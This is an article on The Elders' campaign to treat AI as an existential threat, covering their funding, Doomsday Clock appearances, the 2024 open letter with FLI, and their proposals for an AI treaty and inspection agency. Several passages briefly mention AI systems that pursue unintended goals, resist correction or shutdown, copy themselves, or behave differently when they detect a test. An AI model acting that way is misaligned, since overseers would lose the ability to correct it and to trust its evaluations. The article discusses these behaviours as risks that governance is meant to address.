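# The Elders and their campaign on AI as an existential threat

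## The Elders and how they came to call AI an existential threat

The Elders are a group of former presidents, prime ministers, senior United Nations officials and human rights campaigners who work for peace, human rights and a sustainable planet. Nelson Mandela founded the group in 2007. Before 2023 it worked on issues including armed conflict, climate change and nuclear weapons. In May 2023 its members added artificial intelligence (AI), declaring that without proper global regulation it threatens the existence of humanity. Since then they have campaigned for international rules on AI, with the United Nations at the centre.

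### Members, methods and money

Seven of the eleven active members are former presidents or prime ministers: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico, Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and Helen Clark of New Zealand. The others are Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Graça Machel, Mozambique's first education minister; Hina Jilani, a Pakistani lawyer; and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon. Santos, Johnson Sirleaf and Mukwege hold the Nobel Peace Prize. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, was deputy chair until June 2025 and is now an emeritus member. None of them made a career in computing. They draw on their experience of running governments and negotiating agreements when they speak about AI, and rely on others for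 their technical premises.

Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired the group from 2007 to 2013, and Kofi Annan, a former UN Secretary-General, from 2013 to 2018. Robinson followed and was chair when the group first issued its warning about AI. On 31 October 2024, The Elders (2024) announced that Santos, who had negotiated an end to Colombia's civil war after more than fifty years, would succeed her.

The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* sets out three ways of working. The first is private diplomacy, which means confidential talks with serving leaders, on the theory that personal contact at the highest level moves policy. The second is public advocacy through statements, newspaper articles, speeches and social media. The third is partnership with campaign groups, think tanks, academics and international organisations, which helps the Elders gather expertise and reach people they would not reach alone.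 All three depend on leaders caring what the Elders think, as Alistair Fernie, the chief executive, admitted in *Learning from History, Leading for the Future* (2026), the group's review of 2025. Fernie saw truth in two views he heard that year. People often told him that moral authority does not work on leaders who have no respect for it, and others told him that the world needed the Elders' moral voice more than ever.

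The Elders is a small charity registered in England and Wales, with an average of 21 employees in 2025, most of them in London. The Elders themselves are its trustees and take no pay, though the charity spent about £621,000 on their travel that year. It reported income of £3.6 million and spending of £3.7 million for 2025. The largest share of spending, almost £1.2 million, went to work on conflict. The Dutch Postcode Lottery gave just over £500,000, about a seventh of the income. The charity's Advisory Council includes people from the Skoll Foundation, Humanity United and Richard Branson's Virgin Unite.

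More specialised donors funded the work on AI. One is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI and other technologies. Its grant notice, *The Elders* (2025), lists a recommended grant of $294,160 for the Elders' "Long-View Leadership" project, a 2024 campaign on climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. The Elders use "long-view leadership" to mean political decisions that put future generations, evidence and international cooperation above short-term gain. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Leadership on Existential Threats* reports an award of $258,871 for events and communications on the same four threats, and the Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation* lists $150,000 for a campaign and a 2024 symposium.

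The three sums come to about $703,000, or roughly £550,000 at 2024 exchange rates. The Elders' 2024 review, *Long-view Leadership for Long-term Threats*, reports £554,000 of earmarked income for the existential threats project. The similar totals suggest that these three foundations supplied nearly all of it. The project cost £1.1 million, more than the Elders spent on any of their standing programmes that year.

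So an organisation that exists partly to warn about AI helped pay for a campaign in which the Elders warned about AI. But the Elders had already called AI an existential threat in May 2023, before the campaign began, which suggests that the funding did not simply buy their opinion. The Elders thank a different donor for the programme they opened in 2026, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds uses of AI for the public good. Granted AI, a grant search site, reproduces that foundation's description of a grant to the Elders for "strategic foresight and wisdom" on the future of AI and multilateralism.

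### From a clause in a strategy to a programme

The Elders presented the strategy in January 2023 at the unveiling of the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' yearly symbol of how close humanity is to man-made catastrophe. They committed to three programmes on what they called existential threats: the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. A fourth programme covered conflict, which they considered both a threat in itself and a cause of the others.

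AI appeared only in the chapter on nuclear weapons, where The Elders listed it with hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities as a technology that leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and so makes nuclear war through accident or miscalculation more likely. In the chapter on pandemics, they worried about engineered pathogens and named war, bioterrorism and laboratory leaks as possible sources, but did not mention AI. The Templeton foundation, which had helped to pay for the drafting, later described the strategy as one that also considers AI as a potential threat and a solution, a generous description given how little of the document is about AI.

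Four months later, in late May 2023, The Elders met in South Korea. Afterwards, all eleven members at the time signed a statement calling for strong international governance of AI. They now considered AI an existential threat in its own right.

The Elders' strategy lagged behind their public statements on AI. In February 2024 the group joined FLI in an open letter to world leaders that placed AI beside climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but that month's edition of the Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* kept the old list of programmes. In January 2025 Santos, introducing the review of 2024, named "unregulated AI" as one of four dangers that could do catastrophic and irreparable damage. The March 2025 edition of *Strategy 2023-2027* widened "climate crisis" to "climate and nature crisis" and updated the list of members, but it still mentioned AI only in one sentence about nuclear decision time.

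The review of 2025 shows that the one-year project on existential threats had ended and that the Elders had moved some of its work into their existing programmes. Clark took up AI as part of the work on pandemics. She signed a statement by public figures on the risk that people will use AI to engineer dangerous pathogens, and she spoke to a working group of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare.

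The change came out of a mid-term review. In July 2025 Santos, Machel, Zedillo and Clark met advisers and outside experts in Morocco to discuss whether the strategy still suited world conditions. At their board meeting in London in October, the members kept the four programmes and added a fifth, on AI. The Elders said they had already done some work on AI and that the subject fitted the strategy's concern with leadership and cooperation against existential threats. Fernie called adding the AI programme the biggest decision of the review. The board postponed choosing objectives until its first meeting of 2026.

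Almost two and a half years passed between the Elders' declaration that AI threatened humanity's existence and their decision to create a programme on AI. Part of the reason is probably that the board had approved a five-year plan in 2022, the staff was small, and the Elders believe they achieve most with a few focused objectives. But the delay is also consistent with the Elders having adopted their view of AI before working out what to do about it.

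The programme's public work began in the spring. According to *Mandela's Legacy in Action* (Austin, 2026), the Elders and a group of AI experts issued a declaration on 27 March 2026 urging governments to regulate AI for the public good.

### The reasoning of May 2023

The statement opens with the benefits of AI for health, education and development. The Elders then described the speed of technical progress "without proper global regulation" as an existential threat, but they believed that the right institutions could remove much of the danger. Their later phrase "ungoverned AI" likewise means AI that companies and states develop without binding public rules, not all AI.

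The Elders named two catastrophes that uncontrolled AI could make more likely, an accidental nuclear launch and a bioengineered pandemic. Their existing programmes already covered both, so AI was a new cause of disasters they already feared. They did not explain how AI would cause either one, although a mechanism for the nuclear case can be found in their own strategy, because faster weapons and faster machine analysis leave a president fewer minutes to discover that an alarm is false. They also named malicious use by terrorists and governments, and threats to democracy, human rights and the equal treatment of citizens.

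The Elders noted "with alarm" that many chief executives of AI firms admitted to building systems "whose application no-one fully understands". They also cited a statement, signed by industry leaders and researchers, that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published that same week. From this they concluded that the industry could not be left to regulate itself and that governments should not be as permissive with AI as they had been with the internet. They proposed a treaty and a new international agency, modelled on those for nuclear technology.

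The Elders' argument relies heavily on testimony. They offered no technical analysis or estimate of probability. Their evidence was that the people who build the systems were worried. This is some evidence of danger, since company heads do not usually compare their products to nuclear war. It is weaker than it looks as support for a particular remedy, because the signatories agreed on a single sentence and no policy.

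The Elders also softened that sentence when they paraphrased it. The Center for AI Safety had asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Elders left out the word "extinction" and called AI a "societal-scale risk" comparable to the other two, though they had used the phrase "existential threat" a few paragraphs earlier.

Robinson called the moment a turning point like the start of the nuclear age in 1945. She said AI could change how societies organise themselves, how national politics works and how states deal with one another, so her comparison was more about political upheaval than deaths. It also suited the remedy, since governments eventually created treaties and inspections for nuclear technology.

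### What "existential" means here

Scholars of catastrophic risk use "existential" for a danger that could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A disaster that kills millions but from which the world recovers does not qualify. The Elders use the word more loosely. In their strategy, they wrote of threats that "put all humanity at risk" and said that some of these jeopardise the existence of human life. The already visible harms they cited were extreme weather, a pandemic that killed millions and a war in which people had openly raised the use of nuclear weapons. In practice, they use "existential" for a global and possibly terminal danger that no country can handle alone. AI could therefore qualify in 2023 without anyone showing that it might kill everybody.

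The Elders' wording has since become more specific. Their programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists deadlier warfare, misinformation, mass unemployment, environmental problems, worsening inequality and "existential threats such as ...". The May 2023 statement described the progress of AI itself as an existential threat, but the page uses the term for how people might use AI-assisted weapons, and makes it one of several concerns. That position is closer to the January 2023 strategy. The Elders have continued to pair AI with nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Santos and Mukwege signed a declaration on the two technologies at a meeting of Nobel laureates in the Vatican, which the group published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

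Loss of human control hardly figures in either text. Researchers use the term for a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or switch off. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two best-known scientists to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, have stressed this danger more than any other. The Elders came closest to it in 2023, when they remarked on systems nobody fully understands. Their phrase "uncontrolled AI" refers in context to AI outside public control rather than to this scenario. The programme page does not mention the scenario, but the words "such as" leave room for it, and the Elders have never ruled it out.

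The omission also affects how The Elders explain the crisis in AI governance, which they describe as a failure of political leadership and international cooperation, "not a technical challenge". That view is defensible if the danger is that generals, terrorists or companies will misuse a tool, and former heads of government are well placed to press it. But if the danger is that nobody knows how to control a very capable system, part of the problem is technical, and governments could cooperate perfectly and still lack a safe way to build one. An agreement to stop or slow development would address both dangers, while rules on use would address only misuse.

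### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who study the social effects of AI object to existential language altogether. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money towards hypothetical disasters and away from people existing systems already harm through biased decisions, surveillance or exploited labour. They say it can also flatter AI companies by making their products seem almost magically powerful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this case in March 2023 in response to an open letter from FLI, later the Elders' partner, that called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

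The Elders have replied by naming both kinds of harm. In 2023 they discussed democracy and equal treatment in the same paragraph as nuclear launch. They addressed both more deliberately in the declaration of March 2026, where The Elders and the experts observed that the harms of AI often fall hardest on the most vulnerable, and asked for a broader idea of AI safety that includes AI's "social, political, and economic impact". The signatories included Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Yi Zeng, who directs an institute for AI safety in Beijing.

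The Elders name both kinds of harm, but that does not fully answer the objection, which is about priorities. Ministers have limited time, and an agreement on engineered pathogens does not help someone denied a benefit by a faulty system. The Elders' better argument is that the two kinds of harm share a cause. On the programme page, they blame both on a small number of private developers and on governments that fail to regulate them in the public interest. If they are right, stronger public authority over AI would help with both, and a government that learned to supervise the companies for one purpose could do so for the other. That remains an assumption, because the laws, expertise and opponents differ from case to case.

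The charge is stronger against the 2023 headline than against the 2026 programme. The Elders now want governments to take responsibility for protecting people from AI, to include poorer countries and human rights advocates in the decisions, and to put military uses of AI under international law. The only treaty negotiation they single out in the programme is on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

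## Public warnings through the Doomsday Clock and the 2024 open letter

The Elders have relied on two partners to publicize their warnings. Since 2020 they have helped the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* present its Doomsday Clock, and in February 2024 they published an open letter to world leaders with FLI. They did not warn about AI in their first Clock appearances and only gradually added it to their warnings.

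### How experts set the Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who helped build the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later they put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for apocalypse. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, chose the time after talking to advisers. After he died in 1973, a Science and Security Board of nuclear, climate and technology experts took over. The board now sets the time every year and consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

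The board sets the time through debate among experts, not by calculating a probability. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time. In an interview for Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin said it asks the experts to "set aside all nuance" and judge whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. A second on the Clock therefore has no fixed value. When the board moved the Clock from 90 seconds to 89, it judged the world somewhat more dangerous, but nobody can convert that judgment into a percentage. Because the board sets one time for all the threats together, nobody can work out how much of a change is due to AI.

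In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker called the Clock a stunt meant to frighten people, and pointed out that it stood further from midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in 2007, a much calmer year. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risk, has objected that the Clock's mixture of threats can leave people feeling paralysed. The Bulletin replies that its experts work like doctors, who use their judgement as well as test results, and that the missile crisis lasted only a few weeks. *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) quotes Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, as saying that the Clock should "start a global conversation".

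That is a fair defence of a symbol, but it means the Clock adds little to the reasons the board publishes alongside it. When the Elders cite the time, they cite the opinion of a well-informed committee, much as they cited the opinions of AI researchers in May 2023.

### The Elders at the unveilings

Robinson and Ban were the first Elders to take part, in January 2020, when the board moved the Clock from two minutes to 100 seconds to midnight. In remarks published by The Elders (2020), Robinson named two existential threats, the climate crisis and nuclear weapons, and mentioned new technologies only as something that could make those two worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It Is Now 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2020) identified the technological danger as online disinformation, and Ban, Robinson and Brown (2020), in *Why the world is closer than ever to Doomsday*, likewise complained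 of a corrupted information environment. Robinson also asked the United States and Russia to extend New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, before it expired in February 2021.

The Clock stayed at 100 seconds until January 2023, when the board moved it to 90, largely because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Robinson and Elbegdorj attended the announcement, and Ban contributed a comment. Elbegdorj (2023) recounted in *On existential threats, political leaders are not doing enough* that the Elders also used the trip to present their new strategy and meet the president of the World Bank and American political leaders. Robinson's list of crises had grown to nuclear weapons, climate and biodiversity, and pandemics, according to Medill's *Hands of Doomsday Clock now 90 seconds from midnight*. Neither she nor the Bulletin's press release mentioned AI, although ChatGPT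 had been available for two months. The press release's section on disruptive technology dealt with disinformation, surveillance and threats to satellites.

The Elders added AI to their list in January 2024, eight months after declaring it an existential threat. That month, the board left the Clock at 90 seconds, and the Elders published a short message from Santos, *Collective resolve can steer humanity towards a better future*. He listed the three threats from the Elders' strategy as dangers to human survival and added "the potential risks of artificial intelligence". The English version describes only the AI risks as "potential", while the Spanish version omits the word and refers to the risks associated with AI.

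Santos joined members of the board on stage in Washington for the next unveiling, on 28 January 2025, when they set the clock at 89 seconds to midnight. His speech, published by the group as *Every second counts*, included two sentences on AI. In the first, he warned that it was "racing ahead of our ability to govern it", even though UN member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology with provisions on AI, the previous September. In the second, he warned of military AI and automated warfare between rival states that together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He asked governments to keep to the Paris climate agreement, support the World Health Organization and sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He also called for action against misinformation, which he blamed largely on the reckless use of new technologies, but he made no specific request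 about AI. A few weeks later, Clark's *The Doomsday Clock is moving again* gave "unregulated AI" the same weight as the other three threats.

No Elder seems to have taken part in January 2026, when the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's press release, *Failure of Leadership* (Starkey, 2026), quoted the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa as the outside voice. By then the Bulletin's experts were discussing AI in more detail than the Elders ever had at an unveiling. *Disruptive technologies* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) covered AI-designed pathogens, deepfakes and AI in nuclear command systems. It warned that relying too heavily on opaque software could be dangerous even if a person always makes the final decision to launch, and it called for talks between the United States, Russia and China on military AI.

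The Elders cited the new time a week later, in a statement on the expiry of New START. They did not mention AI, although they had voted three months earlier to create a programme on it. The omission is understandable in a statement about a nuclear treaty, but it also shows how easily people can use a single number covering many dangers to support an argument about any one of them.

### What the open letter asked for

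The Elders and FLI published their letter on 15 February 2024, the day before the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of ministers, generals and diplomats. Duncan reported in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* that the signatories wanted attendees to take up the four threats. They also had in mind that year's elections, which involved about half the world's adults, and the UN Summit of the Future, where governments would meet in New York in September.

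The letter makes one request for each threat. On climate, The Elders (2024) and FLI asked governments to agree on how to pay for a move to clean energy. They also wanted new nuclear arms control talks and an equitable pandemic treaty. On AI, they asked governments to "start to build the global governance needed" to make AI a force for good.

The AI request is the vaguest of the four. Negotiators were already drafting the pandemic treaty, so anyone could check whether they met their May 2024 deadline, which they missed. However, almost any meeting about AI could count as starting to build global governance. The Elders and FLI had previously asked for more. The Elders had proposed a treaty and an international agency nine months earlier, and FLI had called in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

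The signatories were also less sure of the danger than the Elders had been. They wrote that some of the threats jeopardise life on earth, but that "we do not yet know how significant" the risks of AI will be. In May 2023 the Elders had called the unregulated progress of AI an existential threat without that reservation. The later wording is easier to defend, since nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and a danger of unknown size can still justify precautions. But it does not fit well with a title about existential threats. Perhaps the drafters chose it to win support from climate campaigners, diplomats and musicians as well as people already worried about AI.

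Much of the letter concerns the character of leaders. Long-view leaders, in this account, try to solve hard problems instead of managing them, follow scientific evidence and listen to the people their decisions affect. The authors added five principles:

- think beyond the political cycle, for present and future generations;
- accept compromise and collaboration for the good of the whole world;
- show compassion and design policies that respect equal dignity and rights;
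- uphold international law, with transparency and accountability;
- offer a hopeful vision of a shared future instead of playing on past divisions.

Few politicians would reject any of these in public, so they suit a broad appeal but are a poor test of conduct. A president could endorse all five and still disagree with the Elders about whether to slow AI development or who should inspect it. In the most demanding passage, the authors expect leaders to act on both current concerns and long-term risks, "often at the expense of vested interests". For AI, those interests would presumably be the companies, but the letter does not name them.

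### Who signed, and what the numbers show

All eleven active Elders and two emeritus members signed the letter. Mukwege signed as an outside supporter and joined the group the following month. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the letter scientific authority on AI. Other signatories included Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN climate negotiations; Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency; and the former prime ministers Gordon Brown and Julia Gillard. Some were already close to the organisers. Richard Branson and Peter Gabriel are patrons of the Elders, and Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky work for FLI. The Elders' published list of prominent signatories includes many former heads of government, but no serving ones and nobody who runs a leading AI company.

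The published signature totals differ widely. Duncan counted more than 130 prominent signatories on the day of publication, and The Elders later gave over 150, from nearly 60 countries. Both figures probably count the same invited group at different times. The larger totals include members of the public, who could add their names online. The Elders reported nearly 4,000 signatures in their review of 2024 and over 4,000 on a timeline of their history. The Future of Life Institute's page for the *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* shows only 2,672, which cannot simply be an early count because the same page lists another letter from March 2026. The institute may have removed duplicate or doubtful names, or The Elders may have counted differently, but neither has explained the gap.

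About 150 prominent people signed the open letter, followed by a few thousand others. In one place, the Elders overstated this by describing all of the nearly 4,000 signatories as "global leaders, experts, and public figures".

Either total is small compared with those for FLI's other letters. The 2023 call for a pause has 31,810 signatures, and a 2025 statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence has 134,015. Both are only about AI and make a specific demand. The comparison is rough, because the letters came out at different times and with different publicity, but it gives no sign that adding three more threats attracted more signatories. The joint letter's signatures are also weak evidence of support for regulating AI, since someone could sign because of climate change and have no opinion on AI.

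Press coverage is similarly ambiguous. Le Monde, Bloomberg TV, the BBC World Service and El Mundo covered the letter, which shows that former presidents and famous scientists can still attract press attention. Over the whole of 2024, the Elders counted 5,830 media mentions, only 6% more than the year before. Mentions in Brazil rose much more, which they attributed to their meetings with Brazilian leaders and not to the letter. They also reported a "combined reach" of 15.9 billion, about twice the world's population, so the figure must count the same people many times. On X, the number of times their posts appeared on a screen more than quadrupled, while likes, replies and other responses fell by 17%. None of these figures shows whether a minister read the letter or changed a policy because of it. The Elders did commission a poll of 10,000 people in five countries on attitudes to existential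 threats, but a single poll cannot show whether a campaign changed those attitudes.

### The films and the New York event

Robinson and Tegmark followed the letter with an article in Le Monde in March 2024. On 4 September the Elders and FLI released a series of short films in which outside experts proposed solutions to each threat. The AI film was the longest, at just over three minutes, and the only one with two experts: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Kate Kallot, founder of Amini, a company that works on Africa's shortage of environmental data.

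The Elders' *Long-View Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024), a set of materials for organisations promoting the films, was much sharper about AI than the letter. It warned of systems that exceed human abilities "with no guarantees on what internal goals they might have". The Elders hardly mention this fear of losing control in their own statements. The pack said that legislators should set red lines, and that developers should have to prove that their systems do not cross them, for example by copying themselves or advising terrorists on how to build weapons. This would put the burden of proof on the company, as with a new medicine, instead of leaving regulators to find the danger. Robinson and Santos later signed a separate call for international red lines.

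On 20 September, just before the Summit of the Future, about 200 diplomats, officials, academics and campaigners attended an Elders event in New York. Tegmark gave the main talk, largely on nuclear weapons and AI. Two discussions followed between older and younger speakers, one on nuclear disarmament and the other on governing AI. The Elders and a group of young experts then signed a joint call to action, and the Elders raised its themes in a private meeting with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. AI was one of the event's two main subjects, whereas it had been the last and least certain item in the February letter.

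### Whether AI belongs on the same list

The Elders group the four threats together because no country can deal with any of them alone. A state that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's, and one that restrains its AI companies may worry that a rival will not. In The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?*, Tegmark pointed out that governments had already banned biological weapons and begun to repair the ozone layer.

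The threats can also make one another worse. In the Vatican declaration of July 2026, which The Elders published, the Nobel laureates argued that AI could help attackers break into critical infrastructure and could sharpen economic rivalry between nuclear-armed states. They added that AI-driven propaganda destroys the shared facts that states need to verify arms agreements. The Elders already talk to governments about nuclear weapons, so they have good reason to raise AI in the same meetings.

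But threats that all require cooperation may still need different remedies. Tegmark's examples succeeded, to the extent they did, through separate, specific agreements. The ozone treaty worked because governments knew which chemicals to phase out. Climate negotiators can measure emissions, and arms inspectors can count missiles. AI is mostly in private hands, its software is easy to copy, and experts disagree about which systems are dangerous. Unlike nuclear warheads, the AI systems that pose risks are often the same ones that provide benefits.

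Grouping AI with the other threats led the Elders and FLI to make at least one doubtful claim in the letter, that the knowledge and resources to address all these challenges exist and that leaders lack the will to use them. This is plausible for clean energy and pandemic preparedness, but much less so for AI. If nobody can guarantee what goals a very capable system will have, as they suggest in their own film materials, then some of the necessary knowledge is missing.

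The case for addressing AI together with nuclear weapons is considerably stronger than the case for addressing it together with climate change, because AI in a nuclear command system is a single problem with an identifiable remedy. The laureates asked for a treaty against reckless uses of AI in such systems, so that people keep meaningful control over any launch. A government can accept or refuse such a treaty, but it could not really accept or refuse the letter's request to start building global governance.

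## The international AI rules and agency the Elders ask for

The Elders' proposal of May 2023 was much more specific than the open letter they later published with FLI. They named the UN body that should draft an AI treaty and described the agency the treaty should create. They have changed their proposal several times since. Meanwhile, UN member states have set up a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, both much weaker than the agency the Elders first proposed.

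### How the 2023 proposal would work

The Elders argued that no existing international agency had the mandate and expertise to make AI safe, keep its use within human rights law and share its benefits with poorer countries. They encouraged "a country or group of countries" to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty creating one. The commission is a UN body of 34 legal experts that drafts treaties and codifies international law. The proposal involves five steps:

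1. A government puts a resolution to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto.
2. The commission appoints one of its members to study the subject, debates drafts at its yearly sessions in Geneva, and revises them after governments comment.
3. The Assembly decides whether to turn the commission's draft into a treaty, usually by calling a conference.
4. Governments negotiate the final text, and each one ratifies it under its own constitution. The treaty takes effect once enough of them have done so.
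5. The members fund the agency, hire its staff and agree to let inspectors in.

No government appears to have taken the first step. The closest precedent is the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. Trinidad and Tobago, which wanted a court for drug traffickers, raised the idea in 1989, and the UN General Assembly referred it to the International Law Commission. The commission delivered a draft in 1994. Governments spent four more years rewriting it and another four ratifying it. So a small country can start the process the Elders described, but the result may take a long time.

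The two nuclear precedents, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), took less time. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and checks the NPT's safeguards. The table counts time from the first formal call for each institution or treaty.

| | First formal call | Text adopted | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | December 1989 | July 1998 | July 2002 | about 12½ years |
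| NPT | December 1961 | June 1968 | March 1970 | about 8 years |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | about 3½ years |

An AI agency requested in May 2023 would start work around the end of 2026 if it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, and around the end of 2035 if it took as long as the ICC.

The IAEA was created quickly because the leading nuclear power wanted it. President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech to the General Assembly, and American diplomats drafted its statute with a small group of other countries. The International Law Commission was not involved. The Elders therefore combined the IAEA as a model with a slower procedure, closer to the ICC's. They did not explain the choice, but it may have appealed to them because a country with no leading AI company could start the process without permission from a country that has several.

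### What nuclear inspectors count, and what AI inspectors might

Under the NPT, most members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that tested weapons before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. The Elders had a similar exchange in mind for AI, since they wanted safety rules and wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits.

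IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. A state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then visit, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the books, while seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The basic calculation is:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

If a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 512 kg, 8 kg are unaccounted for, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Inspectors then have to work out whether the gap is more likely to come from removed plutonium or measurement error. If they find a violation, they cannot punish anyone, but the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

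Advanced chips are the nearest AI equivalent of nuclear material. Developers need very large numbers of them to train the most capable models, only a few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them use as much electricity as a city. An agency could register chips as they leave the factory, visit large data centres and check the operators' records. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips for large training runs that a company had not declared. The agency could also test finished models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

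AI differs from nuclear material in several ways that make it harder to control. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better methods, so any limit based on chips will go out of date. Inventory checks can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but someone can copy a trained model without removing the original. Inspectors can tell roughly what uranium is good for from its enrichment, but the same chips can train a medical system or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would need to examine the work itself, which companies and armies will want to keep secret. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot show that it lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

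A more basic problem is that the NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to open all their facilities to the IAEA. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, they would inspect countries that are behind and exempt the United States and China, where the most capable systems are. An AI agency would have to place its strictest controls on the strongest states, which the nuclear system never managed to do.

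Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to disease. Governments control disease by watching for outbreaks rather than counting germs, and World Health Organization rules require them to notify others quickly of dangerous outbreaks. A similar system for AI would rely on companies and governments reporting accidents, and would need much less intrusive inspection. But it would take effect only after something had gone wrong, which is late if the accident is as bad as the Elders fear.

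### Objections to the agency

Verification is less of an obstacle than these differences suggest. IAEA inspectors have missed violations too, most famously Iraq's secret enrichment programme, which came to light in 1991. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider powers of access. An inspectorate is useful if it makes large violations hard to hide. An AI agency could start with the largest data centres, which are hard to conceal, and accept that it will miss smaller projects.

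A more serious objection is that treaties are slow. AI developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that takes twelve years could regulate systems nobody uses any more. The best reply is that the treaty need not contain the technical limits. Governments could agree on a short text that creates the agency and lets its members update the limits. They already do something similar under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten controls on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. This would keep the rules from becoming outdated, but there would still be years without an agency.

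The hardest objection is that the United States and China may refuse to join. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Days later he hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Shortly before the meeting, Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). Afterwards, Prescott complained that both governments and the industry had chosen "ceremony over action" (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026).

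The U.S. and Chinese governments are still talking about AI. Shortly after they held a dialogue on the subject, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's public position contrasted with his officials' private discussions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a narrow agreement falls far short of creating an inspectorate, but it addresses one of the two catastrophes the Elders named in 2023.

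Other countries could set up an AI agency without the United States and China, as they did with the International Criminal Court (ICC). Neither country joined the court, and the United States has imposed sanctions on it, which The Elders' *Defend the International Criminal Court or give a green light* describes as an unprecedented attack on the international rule of law. The court can still try the citizens of its members, but an AI agency without the two leading countries could do much less, because its inspectors could not enter the data centres that matter most.

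Supporters can answer that the remaining countries have some leverage. They could refuse to let companies sell uninspected models in their markets, and some control parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. This could work if enough large economies acted together and accepted losing access to the best models, but they seem unlikely to do so soon. The agency probably cannot succeed without the United States and China, even though the procedure the Elders chose can start without them.

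### A smaller request in October 2024

In the non-binding Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states committed to setting up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. On 21 October, The Elders (2024) welcomed these provisions and urged governments to carry them out.

The Elders supported "a connecting role" for the UN, an idea from an advisory body the Secretary-General had appointed. The UN would help national regulators, AI safety institutes and government summits work together, and would bring in countries that have no advanced AI of their own. The Elders did not mention a treaty, the International Law Commission or an agency. They still described AI without proper governance as an existential threat and still wanted "meaningful and enforceable regulation", but they no longer named anyone who would enforce it internationally.

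The Elders probably changed their position because governments had just agreed to something, and they preferred supporting it to repeating a proposal nobody had taken up. The advisory body had also discussed an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, but left it for governments to consider if the risks became more serious. The Elders' new position was more realistic, but it fit oddly with their view of the threat, since a coordinator cannot stop a reckless developer.

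### The 2026 programme and the Principles for Leaders

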